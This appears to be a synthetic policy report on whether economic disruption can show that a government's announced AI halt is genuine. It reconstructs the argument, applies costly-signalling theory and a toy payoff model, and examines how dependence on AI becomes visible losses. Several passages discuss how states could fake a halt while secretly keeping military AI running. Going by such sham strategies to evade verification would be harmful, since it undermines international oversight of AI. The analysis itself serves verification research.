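# Economic disruption as evidence that an AI halt is genuine

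## The argument that a real AI halt must hurt

States that agree to limit artificial intelligence will want to check on one another, and researchers in the young field of AI verification study how they could do it. Most of their proposals deal with computer chips and data centers, but another idea is to look for economic disruption. If a country really switches off AI systems that its businesses and public offices rely on, services should fail, prices should move, systems should go down, and people should go back to doing work that software had taken over. Outsiders should notice this disruption, and they should also notice if a country only pretends to switch off its AI and carries on much as before.

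Suppose a government announces that from midnight every AI service on its territory is off, including those that answer its banks' phones, write and test its software, and translate for its ministries. A rival government has no inspectors in the country and no access to its data centres, but its analysts can still ring the banks, count how often the country's software companies release new versions, and look up what its freelancers now charge for translation or programming. The announcement looks true if hold times have tripled, releases have nearly stopped and translators have doubled their rates, but false if the banks still answer within ten seconds at three in the morning in any of forty languages.

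The sender is the government that announces the halt, and the receiver is the rival that must decide whether to believe it. Either could also be a company, as when a laboratory tells its main competitor that it has stopped.

### Why a receiver would doubt the announcement

The sender may have reasons to lie. One-sided restraint can put a state at a strategic disadvantage, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field written mostly at the research institute RAND. A state that alone restrains its work on a dangerous kind of AI weakens its own industry and still faces the same hazard from everyone else's systems. If the receiver believes a false announcement and halts in return, the sender can build a lead while the receiver is halted.

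That lead need not take long to build. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guessed that if the United States paused AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. (They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants such development stopped worldwide.) If that is roughly right, a country in second place could catch up by pretending to halt for six months while the leader actually halted. A fake halt can also benefit the sender without any new development. If the sender keeps using its existing models for cyber operations or weapons research while the receiver has shut its own down, it gains an advantage from the first day.

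Scher and colleagues predict that China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding chips. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, a freeze requires each side to give up an advantage on faith, and it fails as soon as one side suspects the other of defecting. Disbelieving a genuine halt is therefore also harmful. The receiver keeps its own systems running, and the sender, now bearing real losses for nothing, has every reason to switch its systems back on. The receiver needs evidence that can confirm a genuine halt as well as expose a fake one.

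### Halts, pauses and two kinds of sham

Writers on AI governance use "halt" for quite different things. Baker and colleagues' table of rules that states might want to verify has a single entry for halts, which covers refraining from developing a risky model further or from deploying it at large scale. Those two would look almost entirely different to somebody watching an economy.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) offers a more useful division. It distinguishes between the capacities to restrict training, which produces a model; post-training, which modifies a finished model; and inference, which runs a model to get answers or work out of it. Banks, ministries and software companies use inference and have no direct use for a training run.

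The government in the example announced a *deployment halt*, which shuts down AI systems already in use. A *development pause* stops the training or improvement of new systems while existing ones keep running.

A state could fake a halt in two ways. In a *complete sham*, both public and secret AI use continue. A bank drops its phone assistant's name but keeps the same model answering calls, and the army keeps its models too. In a *selective sham*, public AI services stop, and the bank's customers have to wait for a person, but military, research or government use continues secretly. The difference matters here because only the complete sham leaves the economy as it was.

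### Which halts could disrupt anything

The best-developed proposals for restraint are nearly all development pauses or something milder, and so the economic test has nothing to work on.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would severely restrict AI progress, but it is designed to preserve current applications. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The coalition would also ban some kinds of research and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside monitored facilities. These restrictions might last for decades. But Scher and colleagues say they are trying to protect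 "economically valuable inference on existing AI models", so a bank's phone assistant would work as it did before the agreement.

A halt would still leave some economic traces. Chip orders might fall, along with the share prices of companies whose value depends on future, better models. But those changes reflect what investors expect, so a convincing lie could also produce them. The research ban would put some people out of their current work, but Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands have the relevant skills, which is too few to show up in a large country's employment figures.

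The proposals from inside the industry are more modest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and offers five principles for legislation instead. The one closest to a halt is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before anyone could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The restriction covers only that use, so it would not in itself take a service away from anybody. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier,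 the company will not apply it to research aimed at making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), who quotes these terms in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small.

The forecasting group AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how small the effect would be. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Anthropic has also delayed one pretraining run (the first and largest stage of building a model) by six weeks. In Lifland's modelling, this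 postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate.

Lifland says these estimates are very uncertain, but the kind of effect they describe is clear. Everything that works today keeps working, and some improvement arrives later than it otherwise would have. To detect that delay from economic data, a receiver would have to know when the improvement was originally due, which outsiders never knew. Lifland himself would go much further than Amodei and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. That would also be a development pause, so Beijing would have to judge its sincerity by something other than disruption to the American economy.

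A deployment halt would most plausibly happen late and in a hurry. Barnett and colleagues compare several plans, including one they call Last-minute Wake-up, in which world leaders act only after AI has become very advanced and has already done substantial harm. Governments respond to the emergency and then monitor computing power worldwide, which might allow some approved work to continue or might mean shutting chips off completely. Scher and colleagues also think that acting late would require controls on inference. Their agreement can leave inference largely alone because they want it in force before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or that could automate much of AI research, they say governments would have to control inference as well as training, by more invasive means.

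The argument from disruption therefore applies only to some AI halts, namely emergency shutdowns and any later agreements that restrict the use of existing models. The agreements and waiting periods now under discussion would cause no disruption even if the other side complied, so a receiver who applied the argument to them might mistake compliance for cheating.

### The five premises

No published work appears to set out the argument in full, so the version here is a reconstruction. In it, *dependence* means how much output or service a country loses when AI stops, after people have switched to whatever substitutes they have. *Disruption* means the visible part of that loss: failed services, price changes, outages and shifts in work.

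1. **The sender's economy depends on the AI system.** This is false if people have good substitutes within reach, such as experienced staff, older software or a foreign provider, and can change over at little cost.
2. **Stopping the system causes losses.** This is false if the stoppage misses the systems that people depend on, or ends before the missing work falls due.
3. **Outsiders can see the losses.** This is false if the losses disappear among the economy's ordinary ups and downs, or fall inside organisations that publish nothing, or if the government controls the figures.
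4. **A sham would not produce the same losses.** This is false if the sender can shut its public services while its secret ones run on, or can bring about the losses in some other way.
5. **So seeing the losses supports the claim of a halt, and not seeing them counts against it.** This is false if the losses are about as likely under a sham as under a real halt, however large they are.

Premise 2 adds the timing and target of the halt to premise 1, though it may look like a repetition given how dependence is defined. A tax office may be helpless without its AI system in the month when returns come in but barely need it for the rest of the year, and a halt during those other months would cause no noticeable disruption.

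The two halves of the conclusion depend on different premises. An absence of losses is strong evidence against the sender only if a real halt nearly always does visible damage, which is what premises 1 to 3 together amount to. Losses are strong evidence in the sender's favour only if a sham rarely does such damage, and that depends entirely on premise 4. A receiver can therefore have good grounds for one half and not the other. Suppose a country relies on AI so heavily that any real shutdown would be obvious within hours. If nothing happens, the receiver can call the announcement a lie with some confidence. If the banks' phone lines collapse, the receiver can rule out a complete sham but not a selective one.

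Premise 4 can also be defended with a claim from signalling theory that a dishonest sender would find the losses too expensive to be worth copying, even if a sham halt could physically reproduce them.

Published work contains parts of this argument, but mostly in reverse, treating economic gains as evidence that AI is in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists general economic measures, private financial data, scientific studies and public discussion as likely signs that a country is getting substantial returns from AI. It rates this kind of intelligence gathering as highly feasible within one or two years. Inferring from the loss of those gains that AI is no longer in use is harder, because an economy can decline for many reasons unrelated to AI.

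Baker and colleagues come nearest to making this argument, though cautiously. They say that open sources such as news reports and social media might reveal forbidden AI deployment through its economic, scientific or military effects. They class this as a supplementary method, too limited in scope or too easy to evade to be the basis of a verification regime. The effects might become evident only after the deployment had done harm or given the violator an unfair advantage. A violator could delay them by using AI only inside one organisation, for instance on AI research. It might also be hard to tell quickly whether an advance came from forbidden AI, permitted AI or no AI at all. All three difficulties also apply when the receiver looks for losses as evidence of a halt.

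### What verification proposals rely on instead

Most work in the field focuses on tracking hardware. Advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a narrow supply chain, so a verifier can hope to count them. Scher and Thiergart would locate the chips either by sending inspectors to count them and install cameras or by building chips whose location can be verified remotely. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread a single training run over many sites. Scher and colleagues would use supply-chain records, short-notice inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence work to find existing chips, then give inspectors continuing physical access to check how the chips are being used.

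Baker and colleagues propose a scheme to confirm that a country's declared uses of AI computing power are what it says they are, and that it has no undeclared uses. They describe six largely independent layers of checking that could serve both aims. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, namely taps on the data passing between chips and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

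Economic disruption hardly figures in any of this. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals and tabulates their methods for finding hidden computing capacity. Six of the eight include satellite surveillance, five include monitoring of power consumption and five include protection for whistleblowers. The table has no row for losses in the wider economy. (Power consumption may sound like an economic indicator, but here it is a physical trace of the machines themselves, and it would drop when a data centre went dark whether or not a single customer suffered.)

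Evidence that is easier to gather would still be useful. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches they review are not ready and need years of research and development. Inspections could begin much sooner, but only if the inspected country lets the inspectors in. A receiver could check hold times and freelance rates without new hardware or anyone's consent, and in an emergency these might be among the few things it could check in the first week.

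Baker and colleagues consider a different shortcut, testing a country's public AI products through their websites and programming interfaces. They warn that such tests would not reveal large deployments that are not public, such as those used for disinformation farms, cyber attacks and unsafe research. The same warning applies to the analysts ringing the banks. A queue on a customer line is evidence about the system that used to answer that line, but not about a disinformation farm, which serves no customers. Scher and Thiergart think it somewhat unlikely that states in this kind of contest would offer their frontier models to the public at all. They expect states to use these models internally while publicly available capabilities lag behind, and they note that secret internal systems are harder to monitor than openly deployed ones.

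## Whether disruption is a costly signal

A selective sham causes the same queues at the bank as a genuine halt, but the receiver's analysts might still learn something from the hardship. Perhaps a government that did not mean to halt would not put its public through that to support a lie.

The claim that economic disruption shows an AI halt is genuine treats disruption as a costly signal, an action that persuades because a dishonest sender would lose too much by copying it. Economists and political scientists have studied such signals since the 1970s, and their main result is that a sacrifice proves nothing about sincerity if a liar would make it too.

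### Spence's condition

The classic example of a costly signal is education in hiring. Employers cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be, but they can see how much education the applicant has. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when employers could infer productivity from education, even if it taught nothing useful for the job. He answered that education must be harder for less productive people to get. If it were equally hard for everyone, all applicants would weigh the same wages against the same difficulty, make the same choice, and look alike to employers.

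Spence's worked example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive group *y*, counting effort and time as well as money, and costs the more productive group half that. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker ends up with 2 − *y\** after getting that much education and 1 without it, so this group goes without if *y\** is more than 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *y\**/2 after getting it, so this group gets it if *y\** is less than 2. Education therefore sorts the workers only if *y\** is between 1 and 2, because everyone would get it if *y\** were lower and no one would if *y\** were higher.

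Sobel (2007), in the survey *Signaling Games*, uses the term separating equilibrium for an outcome in which different kinds of sender act differently, so the receiver can work out exactly which kind it faces. In a pooling equilibrium, every kind of sender does the same thing, and the receiver learns nothing about the sender's kind.

The condition concerns costs net of gains, because a dishonest sender will bear a very large cost if being believed is worth more. The receiver therefore needs a signal whose net cost is higher for dishonest senders than for honest ones. Spence also points out that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because the people who acquire it at low cost may be better at one kind of work but no better at another. Similarly, disruption could be evidence that a country has halted its public AI without showing whether it has halted its army's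 AI.

### What kind of cost a halt imposes

Political scientists took up the idea to explain how governments make threats believable. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two methods. A leader can *sink costs* by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or *tie hands* by creating a penalty for backing down later, typically through a public commitment that voters will punish the leader for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

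Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two methods differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining these differences gives four kinds of cost, Fearon's two plus installment and reducible costs. Installment costs fall due later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base built on an ally's soil. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover some of them by keeping its word. For instance, a government that has paid for bomb shelters suffers less if it does go to war.

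Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that X's signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. The participant then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
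|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now, but recovers it by keeping its word | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High installment costs raised the average rating by only 0.35 over a costless threat, a difference that could easily be due to chance. High sunk costs raised it by 0.85 and high reducible costs by 1.84. A low cost made no significant difference except where the sender could recover it. Quek suggests that installment costs count for less because they are distant and the sender may never incur them.

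The participants were ordinary people judging a threat in a very short story, so their responses are weak evidence of how intelligence analysts would judge a halt. (Quek cites a study in which an elite sample responded to costly signals much as the general public did.) Quek's earlier experiments with signalling games are also discouraging. Players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but the players who received this signal were no more likely to give way.

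Disruption resembles installment costs more than it does the other three kinds. Nearly all the losses come after the announcement, and they continue for as long as the halt lasts. The resemblance is imperfect because a government can end the losses at any time by switching its systems back on. Quek allows for installments that the sender might not pay in full, and thinks they may need some hand-tying commitment behind them to be believed. The receiver therefore has good reason to discount losses that a sender only promises to bear. After two months of observed queues, the receiver no longer has to discount the losses from those months, because the sender has already borne them.

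The losses from a halt also give the government an incentive to break its word. A government with tied hands suffers losses if it breaks its word, whereas a government that has halted suffers them for as long as it keeps its word. Quek notes in a footnote that a signal that increased the losses from carrying out a threat would make the threat less credible. By the same reasoning, heavy disruption may be good evidence that the public systems are off today but also a reason to doubt that they will still be off next year.

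### Evidence that nobody sends

A queue that forms because the assistant has gone can inform a rival even if the government never meant it as a signal. This fits a distinction the political scientist Robert Jervis introduced in 1970 between signals and indices. *Robert Jervis*, a 2000 profile by Snyder, explains that signals of an actor's intentions can be cheap, while *indices* of its expected behaviour are "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake". Spence borrowed both words and distinguished them by whether a person can change the attribute at will. Education is a signal because a job applicant can choose to get more of it, while age is an index because the applicant cannot choose to be older.

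The reliability of an index depends on how closely the evidence is connected to the fact. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" for how hard it is to send a signal successfully without taking the corresponding action. Long hold times are fairly hard to fake as evidence that the bank's assistant is off, since a working assistant would normally clear the queue.

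Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices. A government that discovers its rival is phoning banks to check hold times can switch off the banks' AI assistants just to make callers wait longer. The hold time is then no longer an index but a signal by Spence's definition, because the sender can adjust it at will, and its value as evidence again depends on what the adjustment costs. An indicator that the sender doesn't know about, or has forgotten, should keep its value for longer. The receiver therefore has a reason to keep its list of indicators secret, but secrecy would be awkward in a treaty where both sides want to agree on what counts as compliance.

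### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Fearon and Quek wrote mostly about threats, whereas a government that announces a halt is trying to look less dangerous. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is systematically harder than coercion, though not impossible.

In both cases, Yoder says, the relevant cost is the one a hypothetical dishonest sender would bear. The actual sender's cost matters only if it is the same. This is easy to forget when a country is visibly suffering. The analysts can measure how long customers wait and how far software output has fallen, but they need to know how a government with a secret programme would weigh those losses against the benefit of being believed.

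Governments that mean their threats can often signal this without harming themselves. A leader who fully intends to fight loses nothing by publicly vowing to, because the punishment for backing down never arrives. Yoder finds few equivalents for reassurance. Cutting one's forces, signing an arms control agreement that favours the other side, passing up an easy expansion and paying for international institutions all burden a well-meaning state too, and several of them leave it less secure. A deployment halt also burdens a sincere government, which has the same queues as a cheating one, gives up the secret uses that the cheat keeps, and is exposed if its rival doesn't follow.

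Honest states may respond by sending signals weak enough for dishonest ones to copy. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe an optimistic view in which benign states can always find signals "costly enough to be credible, but not too costly to risk sending". For this to work, according to Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

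Yoder also points to confusion about motives. Nazi Germany told the Allies in the 1930s that it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans, which made its aggression look limited. A halt could mislead in a similar way if a government switched off public AI because voters were furious about lost jobs, then presented the shutdown abroad as a concession. The shutdown and the queues it caused would be real, but they would have nothing to do with the military systems that worry the rival.

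In one respect, the receiver has an easier task than the states Yoder discusses. Those states want to know whether another country's goals are compatible with their own, while the receiver wants to know whether the machines are off. A real halt is good enough for now, even if the government behind it is hostile.

### Costly signals in earlier writing on AI

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied Quek's four kinds of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They thought public debate had paid too little attention to costly signals. Their examples of tied hands include public policy statements and commitments to test models. Their sunk costs include licensing rules and investment in testing facilities, their installment costs include continuing verification and tools to account for the chips in data centres, and their reducible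 costs include investment in models that are easier to interpret. Their three case studies cover military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' decisions about releasing language models.

None of the listed measures involves switching anything off, and the brief's general definition of a costly signal would fit a shutdown badly. It describes statements or actions for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down or fails to deliver, whereas a government that has halted AI bears the loss while it delivers. The brief does recognise that some signals are unintentional and that some are costly by accident, which comes closer to describing disruption such as a queue at a bank.

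Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are more pessimistic about the kinds of costly signal that a halt resembles. They imagine that the United States is about to gain overwhelming power through AI and wants to convince its rivals that it would not use this power to destroy them. If it fails, a rival may start a preventive war. In their model, the state sending the signal is either restrained or aggressive, and it loses *c* if there is a war. An aggressive state would gain *V* by using its new power against the rival, while a restrained state would gain nothing from doing so.

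Suppose the state can avert the war by paying a sunk cost *m*. A restrained state will pay if *m* is less than *c*, the cost of the war it avoids. An aggressive state will pay if *m* is less than *c* + *V*, because it avoids the war and also gets the prize. An aggressive state will therefore pay any sunk cost that a restrained state would, so the signal can never separate them. Patell and Guest find the same for installment costs. Tied hands and reducible costs work better in their model, mainly by changing what an aggressive state wants to do. An aggressive state will keep its promise if breaking it costs more than *V*.

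That would make disruption nearly useless as a signal if disruption were only a cost. But the restrained state in this model gets no benefit from restraint itself, while a government that sincerely halts its AI presumably wants the AI off. It may fear that its own systems will escape control, or think that letting them keep running is too dangerous. This gives it a reason, which a cheating government lacks, to accept the losses. Kydd's condition requires this kind of difference.

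Patell and Guest also worry that a government that is restrained today may turn aggressive once it has the power. In their model, a rival goes to war if it thinks this likely enough. The problem is milder for a halt, because the receiver can call the banks again next week to check whether the halt still holds, while a promise of restraint concerns future behavior that nobody can check yet.

### A model of the sender's choice

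A small model can illustrate how much dependence is needed for disruption to separate sincere senders from cheats. The model was invented for this report, and its numbers are arbitrary.

Let *V*<sub>p</sub> be what the sender gains from public AI use and *V*<sub>s</sub> what it gains from secret use. *R* is the reward for being believed, which might be mostly the rival halting in return. *B* is the value a sincere sender puts on actually halting, and it is zero for an insincere sender. The receiver believes the announcement only if it sees disruption. In the model, it observes disruption without error, which real economic data would not allow.

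| What the sender does | Does the receiver see disruption? | What the sender gets |
|---|---|---|
| Continues openly | No | *V*<sub>p</sub> + *V*<sub>s</sub> |
| Selective sham | Yes | *V*<sub>s</sub> + *R* |
| Genuine halt | Yes | *R* + *B* |

A complete sham causes no disruption, so it earns no reward. The sender would do equally well by continuing openly and has no reason to fake a halt.

An insincere sender never halts for real, because a selective sham earns the same reward and keeps the secret use as well. It chooses between shamming and continuing openly. Since *V*<sub>s</sub> appears in both payoffs it cancels out, and the cheat shams only if *R* is greater than *V*<sub>p</sub>. A sincere sender halts if that beats continuing openly, which requires *R* + *B* to exceed *V*<sub>p</sub> + *V*<sub>s</sub>, and also beats shamming, which requires *B* to exceed *V*<sub>s</sub>. Disruption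 therefore separates the two when

*R* < *V*<sub>p</sub> < *R* + *B* − *V*<sub>s</sub>.

With *R* = 6, *B* = 8 and *V*<sub>s</sub> = 3, public AI use must be worth between 6 and 11. Here are three cases with those numbers, and a fourth in which the reward doubles.

| *V*<sub>p</sub> | *R* | Continue openly | Selective sham | Genuine halt, if sincere | Insincere sender | Sincere sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
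| 2 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 14 | Shams | Halts |
| 10 | 6 | 13 | 9 | 14 | Continues openly | Halts |
| 12 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 14 | Continues openly | Continues openly |
| 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 | Shams | Halts |

When public use is worth only 2, the cheat gives up 2 to gain 6, so both kinds of sender cause disruption. A receiver that took disruption as proof of sincerity would be deceived by every selective sham. Once it realised this, it would have to return to whatever it believed before the announcement.

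At a disruption of 10, the signal separates sincere senders from cheats, as education separates workers in Spence's model when the threshold is in the right range. The cheat loses 10 by causing the disruption. The sincere sender loses 10 in public use and 3 in secret use but gains 8 from really halting, for a net loss of 5. The reward of 6 exceeds only the sincere sender's loss.

If the disruption is 12, neither sender halts. The sincere sender would like to, but it would get 14 by halting and 15 by continuing openly. This is Yoder's case of an honest state that finds reassurance too costly. An exemption might make a halt acceptable to the sincere sender. Suppose both sides agree that hospitals and power grids may keep their AI, and that this removes 4 of the 12. If the sincere sender values the smaller halt just as much, it now gets 18 by halting, while the cheat gets 13 by faking a halt.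 Both would still get 15 by continuing openly, so the sincere sender halts and the cheat does not. The most disruptive halt is therefore not always the most informative, because a sincere government has to be willing to carry it out.

When *R* = 12, dependence is the same as in the successful case, but the sham is now worthwhile for the cheat. Public use would have to be worth between 12 and 17 to separate honest senders from cheats again. Large rewards are most likely when the sender is catching up. Scher and colleagues guess that a Chinese company could draw level within about six months of an American pause, which gives some idea of what a believed lie might be worth. Yoder argues more generally that rising powers gain so much from avoiding opposition while they are weak that even hostile ones benefit from cooperating for a time. American observers in the early 2000s had trouble interpreting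 China's cooperative behaviour because a China with hostile aims would have behaved in much the same way.

*V*<sub>s</sub> does not affect the cheat's decision, because the cheat keeps its secret systems whether or not it shams. Disruption removes only the public benefits of AI. A government that wants to cheat to keep its banks, software companies and ministries running at full speed cannot do so while causing convincing losses, since those are the losses it hoped to avoid. A government that wants to cheat to keep its cyber weapons gives up something it cares about less. It may also gain a larger *R*, because secret cyber weapons are more useful against a rival that has switched off its own. Disruption therefore deters the first government much more than the second, which a rival has more reason to fear.

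Secret use also undermines the signal if *V*<sub>s</sub> exceeds *B*. Even a government that honestly values a halt then does better by shamming, so no level of public dependence will separate the senders. With *V*<sub>s</sub> = 9 and *B* = 8, a genuine halt is worth 14 to that government and a sham is worth 15.

To deter the military cheat, a signal would have to put the secret use itself at risk. Patell and Guest discuss an arrangement that might be adapted for this. A state would keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. Chips held abroad would be hard to use for a secret military programme, so handing over enough of them would hinder the cheat in a way that queues at banks do not. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative, and the receiver would still be unsure how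 many chips had stayed at home.

### Whether the government feels the losses

The model treats the sender as a single person who enjoys the benefits of public AI and suffers when they stop. But customers wait on the phone and companies lose sales, while ministers make the decision. A government deciding whether to cheat therefore counts only the part of the public's loss that it feels itself.

Suppose that public AI is worth 10 to the country but the government feels only half of any loss, so it acts as though *V*<sub>p</sub> were 5. A cheating government then gets 9 from the sham and 8 from continuing openly, so it chooses the sham. The analysts see the same queues as they would if the government felt the full loss, but the queues are no longer good evidence. Only actual losses above 12 would deter this government. A government can also feel more than the public does, for instance when a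 few weeks of bad service could bring it down. If it counts each loss one and a half times, *V*<sub>p</sub> is in effect 15, and even a sincere government prefers to continue. The receiver therefore has to judge the sending country's politics as well as its dependence on AI, and it may know far less about the politics.

Any government bears some of the losses. Tax receipts fall when companies sell less, and ministries that relied on AI translation have to find translators. But a government can avoid much of the rest by exempting the companies and regions whose support it needs, or by telling the public that the hardship is the rival's fault. Autocracies may be better able to ignore public anger, but Quek cites recent research suggesting that their leaders also face audience costs, the punishment a domestic public imposes on leaders who break a public commitment.

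Audience costs might also deter a sham, if citizens found out they had put up with months of disruption for a lie. When public use is worth 2, the sham is worth 4 more than continuing openly, so a punishment worth 20 would deter the cheat only if the chance of exposure were above one in five.

The public seems unlikely to punish the government so heavily. Yoder argues that publics are often hawkish and unlikely to punish a leader for reversing a concession to an adversary. He also reports experiments in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a broken promise to a foreign adversary if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States. They do cite one survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible, and they suggest that voters may resent wasted resources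 more than a broken promise alone. A fake halt would waste resources as well as break a promise, so it might anger voters more than an ordinary broken promise. But they might forgive both if the secret programme had put their country ahead.

The gap between visible losses and the sender's own losses may be widest when the sender is a company. An AI laboratory that withdraws a model loses the fees its customers paid. A bank that paid a modest fee for its phone assistant may lose far more than that in business and goodwill, but the laboratory bears none of the extra loss. Analysts who used the disruption at the bank to estimate the laboratory's losses would overestimate them, and so overestimate how unwilling a dishonest laboratory would be to fake a halt.

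## How dependence turns a halt into visible losses

A bank that uses an AI assistant to answer customers' calls loses business in a halt if no staff are ready to take over. If it had kept forty trained people on hand, the same shutdown would cause only some overtime and a morning of disruption. The damage from a halt depends on what people can do without AI, and the number of users is a poor guide to that.

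### Use and dependence

A translator who uses an AI system every morning may recover from its loss within an hour, because she still knows both languages and can draft by hand, though more slowly. Her client may use AI far less but depend on it more, because the client's payments pass through an AI fraud filter that neither of them has heard of. If the filter stops and the payment company has no other way to screen transactions, it must either block payments or let frauds through.

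We can measure dependence by switching the system off, letting people use whatever alternatives they have, and counting the work that still goes undone. Suppose a bank gets 10,000 calls a day, of which an AI assistant answers 8,000 and staff answer 2,000. On the first day of a halt, the staff answer their usual 2,000, colleagues from the branches take 1,000, and a recorded menu handles another 2,000. The other 5,000 calls go unanswered. The bank used AI for 80% of its calls, but its dependence on the first day is 50%. If three months later it has hired enough people to take another 4,000 calls, its dependence has fallen to 10%, so any figure for dependence needs a date.

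The bank has to pay for those extra 4,000 calls. A post on the forum LessWrong, *where will call center workers go*, puts the price of a human agent at $2 to $10 a call, compared with pennies for AI. At $5 a call, the bank would be spending $20,000 a day. Part of the loss has therefore moved from the callers to the bank's accounts, where a foreign analyst is much less likely to see it.

A national halt also removes substitutes that work in ordinary failures. After Anthropic's Claude models failed worldwide on 2 June, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) discussed switching automatically to another company's model or using the same model from a different host. Neither would help if every provider in the country had stopped. A foreign provider might help if the government let people use one, and the receiver's own AI companies could then notice a rush of new customers from the halted country.

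How soon customers notice a halt also depends on whether the AI runs inside a live product or helps to build one. According to Thoughtworks, when a model provider fails, customer-support bots stop responding, data systems that use a model to interpret text stall, and programmers slow down. The bots and data systems are live, so customers can notice the loss at once. But if a coding agent wrote a bank's app, the app still works after the agent stops. Customers notice only when the next version is late, or when a fault that the agent would have fixed overnight is still there a week later.

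### Failed services

No country has yet switched off all its AI, so analysts can only infer when the losses would appear. Live services should fail first, within minutes. Callers are left waiting, chat windows stop replying, and ministry websites no longer answer questions in foreign languages. An analyst abroad can see this by posing as a customer, and travellers and foreign companies that bank in the country will notice it when they use these services.

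Managers start repairing the damage the same morning. Thoughtworks advises companies to prepare fallbacks, such as an ordinary keyword search that takes over when an AI search fails. A company with a fallback stays open but offers worse service, so analysts need to check both whether the page loads and whether the search finds the right form. Companies can also shorten phone queues by closing the line at five o'clock, and customers who have twice waited an hour may stop calling, so hold times could return to normal within weeks while many people still get no help.

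Backlogs take longer to appear. If a visa office receives 1,000 applications a day and can process only 900 without AI, hardly anyone notices on the first day. After 60 working days, 6,000 people are waiting, and the number keeps rising until the office hires staff or people stop applying.

### Prices

Customers who lose AI bid for whatever else can do the job. Freelance translators could raise their rates within days, because demand would rise before the number of translators did, while agencies on annual contracts might not change theirs until renewal. Anyone abroad can check rates by asking for a quote. Translators abroad can also take the work, which spreads the increase over many countries and makes it smaller in each, so the increase would be easier to see for a language with few foreign speakers than for English. Rates should fall again as more people take up translation or customers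 decide to do without it.

Rival AI models may also become more expensive if people in the halted country can still use them. A foreign provider short of computing capacity might instead limit how much each customer can use, which would not appear in its price list.

The price of rented chips may fall, because data centres that used to run the country's models now have idle chips and their owners may cut the hourly rent within days to earn something from them. This assumes that the halt leaves the chips free for other work, such as scientific simulation. If the government seals the data centres, nobody can rent the chips and there is no domestic rent to observe. Rents abroad might rise as customers from the halted country look for computing there. A secret programme could also keep rents from falling by taking over the idle chips, but outsiders would have trouble telling its demand from anyone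 else's.

### Technical outages

Some software cannot run without an answer from a model. Thoughtworks reports that during the June failure, companies' systems that called Claude received many error codes. Such an outage can stop work that has little to do with AI. A warehouse that uses a model to read delivery notes may be unable to ship anything, even though its forklifts and drivers are available.

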